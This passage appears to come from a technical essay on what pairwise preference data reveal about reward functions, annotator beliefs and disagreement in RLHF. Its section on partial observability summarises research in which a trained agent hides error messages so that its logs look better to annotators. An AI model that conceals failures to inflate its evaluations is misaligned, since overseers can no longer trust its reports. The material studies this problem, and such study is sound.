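The optimal language model multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r(x,y)/τ) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Adding an offset c(x) to the reward multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, exp(c(x)/τ), so the rescaling removes it. The reward's scale doesn't cancel, because tripling the reward gap between two responses changes the factor by which training multiplies their odds from exp(gap/τ) to exp(3 × gap/τ). Direct preference optimization has the same properties, because it defines the reward as τ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, plus an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

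Suppose there are two prompts, the painkiller question and a request for a birthday rhyme, each with two responses. For each prompt, 73 percent of annotators choose the same response. The starting model gives each response a probability of 1/2, and τ is 0.5. Each row of the table fits the votes perfectly.

| Painkiller scores (noise) | Rhyme scores (noise) | Probability of the preferred painkiller answer | Probability of the preferred rhyme |
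|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (1) | 1 and 0 (1) | 88% | 88% |
| 11 and 10 (1) | 1 and 0 (1) | 88% | 88% |
| 3 and 0 (3) | 0.5 and 0 (0.5) | 99.8% | 73% |

The last row could well be the true one. Perhaps the difference between the painkiller answers matters a lot, but annotators know too little about medicine to judge it reliably. They may also judge the rhymes very consistently even though the difference between them is slight. Ordinary training assumes equal noise and produces the first row. The language model then gives the worse painkiller answer 12 percent of the time instead of 0.2 percent, and it gives the better rhyme too often. Changing τ can't correct both errors, because τ is the same for every prompt.

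A "true gap" of 3 means something beyond what the votes show if people have preferences among lotteries. Under the last row, a person would be indifferent between getting the better rhyme for certain and having a one-in-six chance of getting the better painkiller answer, if they otherwise got the worse response to each prompt. Comparisons within a prompt never involve such trade-offs.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order. That is enough when a developer generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, but not for RLHF, as the table shows.

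### When no scores fit the data

All of this assumes that scores exist. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop the assumption and start from the records. Let P(x,y,y') be the share of records in which the prompt is x, y won and y' lost. They define the conditional preference distribution as

ω(y over y' given x) = P(x,y,y') / [P(x,y,y') + P(x,y',y)].

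This is the fraction of comparisons between y and y' in which annotators chose y. Unlimited data would determine it for every pair they compare, whether or not anyone has a stable score in mind.

Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these fractions exactly when there is a positive function h such that

P(x,y,y') / P(x,y',y) = h(x,y) / h(x,y')

for every compared pair. The score is then the logarithm of h. The condition restricts how the votes on different pairs fit together. If 73 percent prefer a to b and 73 percent prefer b to c, the odds are e to 1 each time, so the odds of a over c must be e² to 1, or 88 percent. If the actual figure is 60 percent, no set of scores fits.

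*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that n responses form n(n−1)/2 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model's scores supply only n−1 independent gaps. With ten responses, the model describes 45 probabilities using 9 numbers. With only two responses, there is one gap for one probability, so some gap fits any vote that isn't unanimous. Data with one pair per prompt therefore can't contradict the Bradley–Terry model within any prompt, even if the model is badly wrong. A contradiction can appear only if the developer also restricts how scores vary from prompt to prompt.

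Pukdee and colleagues also connect the model to how developers produce the responses. Suppose that, for each prompt, one process generates the winners and another generates the losers, independently of each other. Write p₊ and p₋ for the probabilities with which they generate each response. Then

P(x,y,y') / P(x,y',y) = [p₊(y) p₋(y')] / [p₊(y') p₋(y)],

which has the required form with h = p₊/p₋. So the Bradley–Terry model fits, and the score of a response is log(p₊/p₋). A response that the first process produces three times as often as the second gets a score of about 1.1. If a developer simply labels a strong model's answers as winners and a weak model's as losers, the score therefore measures how typical a response is of the strong model. That may not be the same as how good it is.

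They also prove a converse, that whenever scores fit, some independent pair of processes would produce the same conditional preference distribution. But the actual data need not have come from such processes. For example, if a developer draws two responses at random from one language model and annotators choose exactly according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the winner and loser are generally dependent, because the probability of each result includes a factor that depends on both. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, such as when someone creates the winner by editing the loser. Looking more closely at such cases is reasonable, but dependence alone doesn't show that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

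Training returns scores even when none fit the votes exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences between the actual and predicted votes on each pair, where each pair is weighted by how often annotators compared it. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they match. The fitted scores therefore give the predictions closest to the actual votes that the Bradley–Terry model can make, where closeness depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

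When preferences form a cycle, the fitted scores can depend heavily on which pairs the developer compares. Suppose 73 percent of annotators prefer a to b, 73 percent prefer b to c, and 73 percent prefer c to a. If the developer collects all three comparisons equally often, the best fit gives all the responses the same score. If the developer collects only a against b and b against c, the scores for a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0, which fit the data perfectly but predict that 88 percent of annotators will prefer a to c, when only 27 percent do. If the developer instead collects only b against c and c against a, a gets the lowest score.

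Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this problem. Pukdee and colleagues built two artificial sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores. One followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the other couldn't be fit exactly by any scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting ones in both cases, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley–Terry set and 6.6 points for the other.

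### Which responses annotators have compared

Preference data can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two that annotators have compared. Fang and colleagues explain that the scores are identified up to a single constant only if this graph is connected, meaning that we can get from any dot to any other along the lines. If annotators compare only a with b and c with d, we can add 10 to the scores of both a and b without changing the prediction for either pair, so one prompt can have several offsets. Prompt offsets arise because ordinary preference data don't compare responses to different prompts.

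Even a connected graph may not give finite estimates. A response that has won all its contests gets an infinite score, because raising its score always improves the fit. Ford showed in 1957 that a finite best fit exists only if, however we divide the responses into two groups, each group has a response that has beaten one in the other. This condition always fails when one annotator judges one pair once.

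Preference data are mostly of this kind. Sun and colleagues note that typical reward-model data have about half as many comparisons as responses, whereas a public ranking of 130 chatbots is based on more than 1.7 million comparisons. Reward models avoid this problem by computing every score with the same function of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, provided the true scores vary smoothly enough with a numerical representation of the text.

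The proof depends on that smoothness assumption. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) show what can go wrong when the assumption is too weak, even if people never make mistakes. Suppose someone prefers larger numbers, and an experimenter asks about more and more pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of questions, some continuous preference still fits every answer but ranks 0 above 1. Chambers and colleagues solve this by assuming that preferences respect a known order, such as more money being better than less. Responses to a prompt have no obvious order of this kind. Even with such an order, Chambers and colleagues find that utility functions are harder to determine than preferences.

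A model with shared parameters also needs a different measure of connectivity, because a comparison of two responses can affect the scores of others. Pukdee and colleagues take two candidate score functions and divide their disagreement about the score gaps between compared responses by their disagreement about the responses the developer cares about. The connectivity degree is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of candidates. If it is near zero, two functions that score the important responses very differently could fit the data almost equally well.

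They computed a version of this connectivity for simple reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested on one of them, UltraFeedback. SHP had a connectivity of 15.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the model trained on it chose the right response 78 percent of the time. PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, had a connectivity of 0.85 × 10⁻⁴ and an accuracy of 75 percent. UltraFeedback's own training data gave the highest accuracy, 82 percent, with a connectivity of only 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ but larger score gaps. With only four datasets, these results are suggestive at most.

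### Comparisons across prompts

A developer could supply the missing lines by showing an annotator two prompts, each with one response, and asking which response is better. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies the Bradley–Terry formula to such comparisons, using the gap r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂).

Under that formula, comparing an answer to one prompt with an answer to another fixes the offset between the two prompts' scores. Suppose the fitted scores are 1 and 0 for the painkiller answers and 1 and 0 for the rhymes. If 88 percent of annotators prefer the better painkiller answer to the better rhyme, the gap between those two is 2, so the painkiller scores rise to 3 and 2 if the rhyme scores stay fixed. With 1,000 prompts, 999 such comparisons that connect all the prompts would leave only one constant undetermined for the whole dataset.

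Cross-prompt comparisons can also reveal relative scale if they are all equally noisy. Suppose the log-odds of beating the better rhyme are 0.75 for the better painkiller answer and −0.75 for the worse one, and the better painkiller answer beats the worse rhyme with log-odds of 1. Then the gap between the painkiller answers is 0.75 − (−0.75) = 1.5 in units of this noise, and the gap between the rhymes is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The painkiller gap is six times as large, as in the last row of the earlier table. The developer could not have learned this from any number of comparisons within each prompt.

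Comparing responses across prompts requires assuming that every response to every prompt has a value on one common scale, and that annotators use that scale. "Which is better?" could mean which response is better written, which does more of what its user asked, or which matters more to its user's life. Each reading would produce different offsets. No one faces such a choice in practice either, since a user who asks about painkillers isn't offered a rhyme instead. Karni and Schmeidler had the same difficulty when they asked a football fan to compare the stadium in the rain with home in the sunshine.

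A reward model will produce scores that developers can compare across prompts even without training data that compares responses to different prompts. If it has learned that politeness adds 1 to a response's score, it may rank a polite answer to one question above a rude answer to another. That ranking comes from the assumption that nothing about the prompt alone affects the score.

Sun, Shen and Ton recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason, efficiency. Shen and colleagues show that in a linear reward model, a comparison is most informative when the two responses differ in many features and the vote is uncertain. The vote contributes p(1−p), which is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 for a 99–1 split. Allowing different prompts gives the developer more varied pairs to choose from, and in their experiments it made labeling considerably more efficient. This gain could be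 worth having even if nobody needs the offsets, but it still requires annotators to judge cross-prompt pairs by the same scores as ordinary ones.

### Behavior in several steps

An AI agent that books a flight takes many steps, and an annotator may compare two whole attempts or two excerpts. Researchers usually assume that each step has a reward and that people compare the totals. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what such comparisons determine. Write R(s,a,s') for the reward when action a takes the agent from situation s to situation s', and γ for the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. (Researchers in this field call the situations "states", but they are not states in the decision theorist's sense.)

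Potential shaping gives every situation a number Φ(s), with zero for final situations, and changes the reward to

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

When we add up the discounted rewards of a complete attempt, the terms for the intermediate situations cancel, and the total changes only by −Φ(start). For example, suppose the agent gets 10 for booking a flight and nothing for anything else, and γ is 1. If we set Φ to 4 once the agent has found a flight and to 0 in every other situation, it gets 4 for finding the flight, 6 for booking it, and −4 for giving up after finding it. Every complete attempt still totals 10 or 0. But an excerpt that stops when the agent finds the flight now totals 4 instead of 0, so comparisons of excerpts can distinguish the two reward functions.

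The table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited data. In every case, the data also do not determine the rewards for steps the agent can never take.

| What annotators compare | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Excerpts of any length, with logistic noise | Nothing else |
| Complete attempts, with logistic noise | Potential shaping with the same Φ for all starting situations |
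| Excerpts of any length, without errors | At least the unit; in some tasks, much more |
| Lotteries over complete attempts, without errors | The unit, and potential shaping with the same Φ for all starting situations |

Noisy choices reveal more than error-free ones here only because the noise has a known form and size. If its size is unknown, the unit is again undetermined. Φ must be the same at every start only if annotators compare attempts that start differently. If they compare only attempts with the same start, each start can have its own Φ, which is exactly a prompt offset.

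Potential shaping never changes which behavior is optimal, so a developer who wants only the best behavior in the same environment can ignore it. Moving to a new environment is riskier, because the agent may be able to take steps that were impossible before, and the comparisons provide no information about those steps. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for demonstrations of good behavior, which leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained when actions have different effects in the new environment.

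People may not compare totals at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the total reward within an excerpt its partial return, and propose that people judge excerpts by regret instead. If actions have predictable results, the regret of an excerpt is

V(start) − [partial return + V(end)],

where V is the most reward the agent could still earn from a situation. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and is five steps from its goal. Two steps toward the goal have a partial return of −2, and so do two steps away from it. But the first excerpt has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial-return model predicts an even split between them, while the regret model predicts that 98 percent of choices will favor moving toward the goal.

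Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret always identify which behavior is optimal, though not the reward function itself. An excerpt has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked excerpts show all the optimal actions. Choices based on partial return can fail to do this in three ways:

- If people make no errors, their choices may not show which risks are worth taking. Suppose a gamble pays either 11 or −10 with equal chances, and the safe option pays 0. People rank winning above safety and safety above losing, but they would do the same if the prize were 9, when the gamble is no longer worth taking.
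- If tasks can end early, adding a constant to every step's reward can change what is optimal. An agent that loses 1 point per step should hurry to its goal, but one that gains 1 point per step should avoid it. Comparisons of excerpts of equal length can't distinguish these cases. The excerpts in Skalse and colleagues' theorem could differ in length, which is why it avoids this problem.
- If each excerpt is a single step, as when developers treat a whole chatbot response as one action, the choices don't depend on the discount factor. In a longer task, the discount factor can determine which behavior is best.

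These results compare what each kind of choice would reveal, but the choices alone can't show which kind people are making. Regret is the total amount by which the actions in an excerpt fall short of the best one available at each step. If we define a new reward for each step as the negative of that step's shortfall, choices based on regret under the old reward are identical to choices based on partial return under the new one. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to know the rewards already or restrict what they could be. The regret model also assumes that people can recognize the best action, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when the annotator has little expertise.

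## Proofs about annotators who are unsure of the facts

An annotator who judges the painkiller answers by expected value combines a guess about the user's medicines with a view of how much the warning matters. A developer often needs to know the guess and the view separately, but comparisons reveal only their combination.

### The painkiller example in numbers

Let p be the probability the annotator gives to the user taking an interacting medicine. Compared with the short answer, the warning gains v₁ if the user takes one and costs v₂ in needless worry and extra reading if not. The expected advantage of the warning is

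p × v₁ − (1 − p) × v₂.

Suppose Ana thinks that few users take such a medicine but that a missed warning would be serious. Ben thinks that half of users take one, but that the interaction is mild and an unnecessary warning is nearly as bad as a missed one.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the user takes an interacting medicine (p) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gain from the warning if so (v₁) | 10 | 2 |
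| Cost of the warning if not (v₂) | 1 | 1.8 |
| Expected gain against expected cost | 1.0 against 0.9 | 1.0 against 0.9 |
| The same values when p is 0.3 | 3.0 against 0.7 | 0.6 against 1.26 |

For both annotators the warning is ahead by 0.1, so under the Bradley–Terry model each chooses it 52.5 percent of the time, and a reward model trained on Ana's votes would be the same as one trained on Ben's. Suppose the deployed system can infer from earlier messages that p is 0.3 for this user. The warning is then the better choice by Ana's values but not by Ben's. With τ at 0.5 and even starting odds, a language model trained on Ana's values would give the warning 99 percent of the time, and one trained on Ben's would give it 21 percent of the time. The better choice differs between Ana and Ben whenever p is between 0.09 and 0.47.

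Ben's probability for an interacting medicine is five times Ana's, and his gain from the warning is a fifth of hers, so the product is the same. This is the same rescaling that hid Smith's beliefs. One pair of responses reveals only the difference of 0.1. Comparisons with other responses might reveal the 1.0 and the 0.9 separately, but they can't separate the annotator's probabilities from their utilities while the annotator's belief stays the same.

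The example assumes that annotators maximize expected value, that the choice of response doesn't affect which medicines the user takes, and that both annotators' choices are equally noisy. Mononen proved that people who consider a range of probabilities can reveal more.

The ambiguity is harmless if the annotator's belief is accurate and the deployed system knows no more than the annotator did. If 10 percent of the users who send this prompt take an interacting medicine and Ana's values are right, then 0.1 is the correct average advantage, and nobody needs to separate her belief from her values. The ambiguity also doesn't affect the ranking if one response is better in both states, or if the system learns for certain what the user takes, because Ana and Ben agree about those cases. Errors can arise when the system has only partial information or the annotator's belief is mistaken. For example,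 if Ana's values are right but the true share is 30 percent, the advantage should be 2.3.

### Annotators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same difficulty in AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Skalse and colleagues proved that if annotators see complete attempts and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, their choices determine the return function (the total reward of each attempt) up to an additive constant.

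Now suppose the annotator sees only a log. The annotator forms a belief B about which attempt produced it, and judges the log o by its expected return:

Σ B(attempt given o) × G(attempt),

where G is the return function.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation is worth 10, and a failed one is worth −5. The agent can also use a setting that hides error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −6. After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had installed the drivers and stopped.

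If the annotator thinks these two explanations equally likely, the log has an expected return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2, which is higher than the −4 for a visible failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, hiding errors appears to have an average return of 4.5, but its true average is 3. Normal logging has an average return of 3.5, and the annotator sees it correctly. Standard training assumes the annotator saw everything, so it produces an agent that hides errors.

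Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent does worse at its task to avoid being underestimated, for instance by filling the log with detail the user doesn't want. They prove that if a given attempt always produces the same log, an agent that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly optimal agent that doesn't look best.

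A developer who knew the annotator's beliefs could try to correct for them. Lang and colleagues assume that the developer knows these beliefs exactly, and ask what the choices still leave open. Apart from the usual constant, G and G + D predict the same choices if D meets two conditions. Its average under the annotator's beliefs must be zero for every log:

Σ B(attempt given o) × D(attempt) = 0.

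D must also be a sum of rewards for the situations the agent passes through. The ambiguity vanishes if only D = 0 meets both conditions.

In the CUDA example, the ambiguity remains even when the annotator's beliefs are known perfectly. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. If the annotator thinks both equally likely, the choices depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 10. Values of 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors hidden would fit the choices equally well, and an agent trained on those values would hide errors.

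In another example, the values behind an unclear log can be worked out. An agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging records a failed NumPy installation but not a successful one, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy installed correctly or that the agent stopped after Python. We can work out the value of stopping after Python from other logs. It equals the value of failing after installing Python, plus the difference between stopping immediately and failing immediately, and each of those three attempts leaves a log with only one explanation. If that value is 1, and an annotator who thinks the two explanations equally likely values the unclear log at 3.5, then installing both must be worth 6. The argument assumes that rewards add up, so that a failure lowers the total reward by the same amount before and after Python is installed.

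Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated annotators in four versions of these tasks. Standard training never produced the optimal agent. Training that accounted for the annotator's beliefs produced it in three of the four, but in the fourth, a version of the CUDA task, the agent still hid errors. One of the three successes also involved an ambiguous return function, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

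### Modeling annotators' beliefs

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, because people don't have a probability for every possible history of a complicated task. The evaluator's rating is the sum, over all features, of how much they value each feature times how strongly they believe it is present.

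In their example, an evaluator rates blocks of code, and the features that matter are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it and sees none in the other blocks. The ratings then contain no information about the value of vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favors them fits the ratings perfectly.

We can solve the problem by adding a block with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. Suppose the evaluator rates this block −4 and the block with the missed vulnerability 1, although the two have the same features. The ratings must differ because the evaluator noticed only one of the vulnerabilities, so a vulnerability is worth −5 to the evaluator and both blocks should be rated −4. This works even if the evaluator never discovers the mistake, but the developer has to know about it. In general,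 the ambiguity disappears if we can write the true features of every possible behavior as a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believes the examples have.

Developers will rarely know an evaluator's beliefs this precisely. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of those beliefs can replace the correct one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. These requirements partly conflict, because a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct one. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations, but leave testing to future work.

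A deployed system that estimates p from a conversation can also be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers a learner that uses an imperfect model to infer hidden facts, such as what a user intends. The paper's bound on the error in the learned reward has one term that shrinks as annotators supply more comparisons and another, due to the learner's mistaken inferences, that doesn't. The proof requires the hidden facts to keep changing in a way that lets old mistakes fade. A user's list of medicines doesn't meet this condition, because it stays the same throughout a conversation.

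### Mistaken beliefs about what happens next

An annotator can see everything in an excerpt of an agent's behavior and still be wrong about what will follow it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prove that comparisons can reveal this person's goals anyway. They assume that people judge an excerpt by its bootstrapped return,

r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

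This is the reward earned during the excerpt plus V, the further reward the person expects from the excerpt's final situation, though that expectation can be badly wrong.

They illustrate the result with a robot on a five-by-five grid. Two simulated people both want it to reach the top right corner and stay there. One knows the walls are solid, while the other thinks the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so that every corner looks close to the goal. The two make different choices, but fitting r and V together recovers the same reward function from both. With short excerpts that ended on different squares, about 15,000 comparisons were needed to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

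The crucial assumption is that beliefs affect a choice only through the final situation. Suppose two excerpts end on the same square but only one passes through the goal. V is the same for both and cancels, so any preference between them must come from r. In the simulation, excerpts with the same ending made learning faster, especially when V strongly affected the choices. Excerpts with different endings also work, because each square has a single V that must fit every comparison in which an excerpt ends there.

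The theorem rests on two axioms. First, some reward function expresses the person's preferences over complete futures. Second, the person prefers one excerpt to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first to the one they imagine following the second. They must imagine all these futures using the same fixed beliefs about how the world works and how the agent will act, and under those beliefs the starting point can't affect how often each situation occurs in the long run.

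Learning from regret lacks this protection. If the person sends the robot left because they mistakenly believe it can pass through the wall, a learner whose model includes the solid wall, and treats the person as knowing about it, will infer a large reward on the left.

The theorem also doesn't solve the painkiller problem. It assumes that people know the situations in the excerpt, but Ana and Ben are unsure about the user's present situation. And if we treat each response as a single step, the two responses lead to different situations, so V doesn't cancel.

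A learner that assumes the wrong choice model can infer the wrong reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream and may either enjoy vegetables or dislike them and eat them for her health. They prove that if people choose by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes they consider only the reward within the excerpt, the learner can mistake V for the reward. This happens when people compare single steps from the same starting situation and the comparisons connect all the situations.

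Suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 for reaching a goal, but must first pass through a preparatory state with a reward of -1 and then wait about 100 steps before it can try again. Pursuing the goal gives an average reward of about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward for the preparatory state is 5, the agent maximizes the learned reward by staying there forever. Its true reward is then -1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

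A learner that assumes bootstrapped return is safer, because it can set V to zero if people turn out to ignore the future. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tests ways to influence annotators, including training them, to choose as the learner assumes.

Annotators also have beliefs about the agent's abilities. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An annotator who expects perfect driving will choose the cliff road, and a less capable car trained on that choice may go over the edge. Their model compares each action with the behavior the annotator expects from the agent, instead of with perfect behavior. In their study, priming human participants about an agent's abilities changed the participants'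 choices.

### Ways to separate beliefs from values

A developer could ask annotators how likely the user is to be taking an interacting medicine. Suppose we already know that Ana's expected gain is 1.0 and her expected cost is 0.9. If she answers 10 percent, then v₁ is 1.0/0.1 = 10 and v₂ is 0.9/0.9 = 1. But if she carelessly says 20 percent, we get 5 and about 1.1, and conclude that she wants the warning only when p is above 18 percent instead of 9. Paying for accurate answers might help, because an annotator, unlike Smith, has no stake in which state is true, but someone would still have to check what the user takes.

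If the prompt reveals the state, the guess is unnecessary. When the prompt mentions an interacting medicine, Ana almost always chooses the warning and Ben chooses it 88 percent of the time. When the prompt rules one out, Ana chooses the warning 27 percent of the time and Ben 14 percent. The votes on each prompt now give v₁ or v₂ directly, provided the noise has the same known size in both prompts. This also assumes that the warning is worth as much to users who mention their medicines as to those who don't, which could be false if the people who mention them already know about the danger.

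When the relevant facts lie in the future, a developer can simulate them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on preferences that a language model gave either right after a conversation or after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. They then tested the chatbots with 200 people, who rated the service out of 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

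| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome were almost the same, so immediate judgments would not have shown which chatbot was better. To learn v₁ and v₂ for the painkiller prompt with this method, a developer would need to record which outcome each annotator saw. Otherwise the votes would again mix values with probabilities, which would now come from the simulation.

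Annotators could also get an imperfect clue, such as a note about the user's medicines that is right 80 percent of the time. If the note indicates an interacting medicine, Bayes' rule raises Ana's p to 31 percent and Ben's to 80 percent. If they made no errors, they would still choose alike, because updating preserves the rescaling. But with Bradley–Terry noise, Ana now chooses the warning 92 percent of the time and Ben 78 percent. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) proves that random choices can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if we observe the choices under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other. A single source is enough if we know how its signals relate to the states.

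Drèze's approach of letting people influence the odds is less promising, since annotators can't change what a user takes. Baccelli (2019) also shows that such influence is not generally enough to identify beliefs. But a developer can state the odds and vary them, for example by first telling annotators that 30 percent of the users who ask this question take an interacting medicine, and then changing the figure. Ana's votes will be evenly split at 9 percent and Ben's at 47. At that figure, p, the expected gain equals the expected loss, so v₁/v₂ is (1 − p)/p, which is 10 for Ana and 1.1 for Ben. We don't need to know the size of the noise to find an even split. But the method gives only the ratio of the values, and it fails if annotators don't fully accept the stated figure, as it would have failed with Smith.

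Telling annotators the state and telling them the odds are methods that depend on different assumptions, so a developer can check one method against the other. For Ana, both should give a ratio of 10. If they don't, the noise may differ between prompts, or she may not believe the odds she was given.

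## Proofs about hidden differences between annotators and occasions

Ana's and Ben's votes usually go into the same dataset, with no record of who cast them or in what mood. Let z stand for the hidden context of a vote and P(z) for how often each kind of context occurs. The observed probability of a choice is then an average:

P(y over y' given x) = Σ P(z) × P(y over y' given x and z).

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use this average to treat several problems as one. In their account, z covers the standard an annotator applies and momentary errors of judgment, as well as who is choosing and when.

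### Weak majorities and strong minorities

Suppose 60 percent of annotators value the short painkiller answer (A) above the answer with the warning (B) by 3. The other 40 percent take other medicines themselves and value B above A by 10. If each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own gap, the first group chooses A about 95 percent of the time and the second group almost never does. The share of votes for A is

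0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.57.

A reward model fitted to these votes scores A about 0.3 higher than B. But B has the higher mean utility, because A's average advantage is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2. With τ at 0.5 and even starting odds, a language model trained on the fitted scores gives A 64 percent of the time, while one trained on mean utility would give A about 1 percent of the time.

The votes barely reflect how strongly the minority prefers B, because someone who is already almost certain to choose B can't add much to its vote total by preferring it more strongly. If the minority valued B above A by only 4, A would have the higher mean utility instead of B, but A's share of the votes would rise only from 57 to 58 percent.

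Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the mean utilities from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it gets. They also show that standard training does get the order right if, roughly, hidden context shifts the value of each response by an independent draw from the same distribution. That condition fails here because a single fact about the annotators, whether they take other medicines, determines how they value both answers.

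Mean utility also has a problem: it assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same to everyone. An annotator's choices reveal the utility gap between two options only relative to the noise in those choices, so even a complete record of every annotator's choices wouldn't prove that the minority cares more.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two responses, a reward model trained the standard way ranks them by Borda count, which is each response's average chance of beating another response. The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited votes, compares every pair equally often, and lets each response take any score.

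The proof starts from the best-fitting scores, at which each response's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. Otherwise, moving its score up or down would improve the fit. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so responses with more actual wins must have higher scores.

The result can differ from both the majority's view and mean utility. Suppose annotators make no errors and also compare a third painkiller answer (C), which lists every known side effect.

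| | Value to 60 percent of annotators | Value to 40 percent | Mean utility | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short answer | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 60% | 1.24 |
| B: answer with warning | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
| C: every side effect | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

A wins 60 percent of the vote against B and against C, and it has the highest mean utility. But the reward model gives B the highest score, because every annotator prefers B to C. The model predicts that 58 percent of annotators will choose B over A, when 60 percent actually choose A. If the developer had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher, although no annotator's opinion of A or B depends on C.

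Borda count reflects how high a response stands in each annotator's own ranking, so it gives little weight to extreme values. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be good, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, but that it can also do harm. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on these users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a great deal.

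Borda count is also a well-known voting rule, and voters can manipulate it. In the table, the 60 percent who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. B's Borda count would then fall to 40 percent and C's would rise to 50 percent, so A would have the highest count.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that direct preference optimization also follows Borda count when annotators differ. They argue that the best target for a single language model is the average reward across user types, but that reaching it requires information about the annotators.

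### Giving each response a range of scores

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to detect hidden context. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. To predict a vote, it draws a score for each response from a normal distribution and picks the response with the higher score. Responses that divide annotators should end up with large standard deviations.

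The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, annotators judged which response was more helpful, and in the other half, which was less harmful. The researchers trained models without labels showing which standard applied to each comparison, then measured the share of the variation in scores that the response text explained. The text explained 89 percent of the variation for the helpfulness data alone, 77 percent for the harmlessness data alone, and 53 percent for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data correctly indicated that those records lacked relevant information.

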